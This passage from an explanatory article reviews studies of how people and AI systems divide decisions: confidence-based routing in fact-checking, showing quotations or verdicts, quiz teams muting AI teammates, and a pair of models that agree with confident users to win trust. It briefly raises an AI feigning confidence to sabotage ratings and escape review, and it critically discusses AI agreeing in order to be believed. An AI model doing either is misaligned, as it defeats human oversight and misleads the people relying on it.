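The published figures also imply that the AI was wrong on about 125 of the sentences where it was confident, compared with 111 of those it passed to people. More than half of its errors therefore went unreviewed. Sending the confident sentences to people would not have helped, since their majority vote was right on about 82% of them and the AI was right on about 92%. But a company that used this rule would still need people to check a random sample of the confident answers. Otherwise it wouldn't notice if the AI started making confident mistakes about a new subject. Jain and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility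 that a future AI might deliberately sabotage its ratings. Such an AI could avoid review by appearing confident.

#### What to show the people who get the hard cases

Jain and colleagues then asked whether an AI that was worse than people on these 280 sentences could still help with them. They ran ten versions of the task at the same time, with about 72 different people in each. One group had no AI help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's work. This is how some of those groups compared with unaided people:

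| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | better (79% against 71%) | no clear change (64% against 62%) |
| Verdict only | better | slightly worse, not significant |
| Verdict and confidence | better | worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | much better (86%) | worse |
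| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | much better (84%) | worse |
| Two opposing arguments | no clear change | no clear change |

Only the search results with quotations raised overall accuracy significantly, to 73.3%. (Jain and colleagues report 69.3% for unaided people, but their breakdown implies about 67%.) People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict accepted more of its right answers and more of its wrong ones, which roughly canceled out.

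A quotation can help people even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. It also gives them information they may not have, while a verdict mostly gives them the AI's interpretation of that information. The radiologists who double-counted evidence, by contrast, already knew much of what the AI told them.

Overall accuracy was 91.3% when people assisted by evidence judged the low-confidence sentences, compared with 89.3% when unaided people judged them. Some of that gain may come from practice, because the unaided ratings came from the study's first round, while the evidence-assisted round was open to people who had taken part in earlier rounds.

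With practice, unaided people averaged 82.7% on the full set in a final round, up from 75.1%. Dividing the sentences between people and the AI still scored higher than either alone, at 90.3%, but the quotations no longer helped, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together made people less accurate. An organization that tests a display on beginners may therefore need to test it again once they become skilled.

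### Letting people decide when to delegate

The fact-checking study used a formula to decide who judged each sentence, whereas Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) let people choose in *AI, Take the Wheel*. They ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams and picked AI teammates from 16 systems that other participants had built.

In one part of each game, a moderator read out a question clue by clue, from hard to easy, and the first player to buzz had to answer. A right answer earned 10 points. A wrong answer before the end of the question lost the team 5 points and shut the whole team out of that question. The AI could buzz and answer without anyone checking its answer. A team that didn't trust the AI could *mute* it between questions, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the game.

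The AIs were wrong on 29.4% of their buzzes and the people on 20.0%. If all the wrong answers came early enough to lose points, an average AI buzz was worth 0.706 × 10 − 0.294 × 5, or about 5.6 points. A team could still gain by muting such an AI if its players would have scored more on the same questions. So a team has to know both how good its AI is and how well its players would have done without it.

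Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active throughout. Those teams got 79% of the gain that perfect foresight would have given them. But only 9% of the mutings came at the best moment. Another 73% came too late, often after the AI had lost points, and 18% came too early, by an average of almost 10 questions in a 20-question game. These estimates involve some guesswork, because nobody knows whether a person would have answered correctly if the AI had not answered.

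Muting an AI is also a crude way to delegate. Teams muted more on subjects where the AIs did badly, such as music and spatial reasoning, but they couldn't mute an AI for music and keep it for military history. Gor and colleagues recommend controls that let people delegate by topic or difficulty.

In another part of the game, people worked in the usual way, giving an answer, seeing the answers of two AIs and then making the final decision. Here they achieved synergy. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and a randomly chosen AI teammate's 59.4%, but their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. That is more than the 77.6% they would have got by always picking the right AI when at least one of the two was correct. The questions favored teamwork because their writers aimed them at known weaknesses of AI. The systems also used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and people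 would probably have less to add to a current model's answers.

Confidence scores were a poor guide in these games. When teams chose an answer because of an AI's confidence, they were right only 52.3% of the time. Different people had built the AIs, so a score of 90% from one might not have meant the same as 90% from another. The confidence rule that worked for fact-checking could have done badly here, and an organization that uses several AIs would have to put their scores on a common scale before dividing cases by confidence.

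### An AI that agrees in order to be believed

In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) keep the person in charge of every decision and instead divide the cases between two AI models. They start from the idea that people lose trust in an AI that contradicts them when they feel sure, and then ignore it when they need its help.

In one model of how people use AI advice, people keep their own answer when they feel confident. When they are unsure, they follow the AI with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them in the cases where they are confident. Suppose that in the unsure cases, people are right 45% of the time on their own and the AI is right 75% of the time. If the AI agrees with them in 70% of their confident cases, they follow it in 70% of the unsure cases and get 66% of those right. If it agrees in 95% of their confident cases, they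 get 73.5% of the unsure cases right.

Amin, Yin and Khanna train two AI models. The *aligned* model learns to predict people's answers where they are confident, even if those answers are wrong. The *complementary* model learns the right answers where people are unsure. One model can't easily do both jobs, so the system uses two and, for each case, shows the advice of whichever is more confident.

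They tested this on photographs of five kinds of everyday object, which people find easy, and five breeds of dog, which they don't. No one used the system. The researchers simulated people's decisions from a pilot study with 4,644 human answers, and they stopped training the AI models early to leave room for people to contribute:

| AI | AI alone | Simulated team |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
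| Aligned model | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary model | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for team accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| The two models, chosen by confidence | 82.6% | 75.1% |

People alone scored 65.1%. People working with the combined system did better than any other team, scoring 6 points more than those working with the ordinary model, and Amin, Yin and Khanna present this as the system's main benefit. But the combined system scored 82.6% alone, 7.5 points more than its team, while the ordinary model beat its team by less than a point. The combined system chooses between two models that are each weak overall but strong on a different kind of picture, which made it much better than any of the other AIs. If people didn't have to make the final decision, letting the combined system answer alone would be the most accurate option in the table.

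The design also relies on the simulation's assumption that the AI does no harm by agreeing with a confident person who is wrong, because that person would have ignored it anyway. The quiz tournament calls this into question. When one AI teammate agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to switch to the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time. An AI that agrees in order to win trust could reinforce similar mistakes. For example, a doctor who took its agreement for an independent second opinion might skip a test that would have shown she was wrong.
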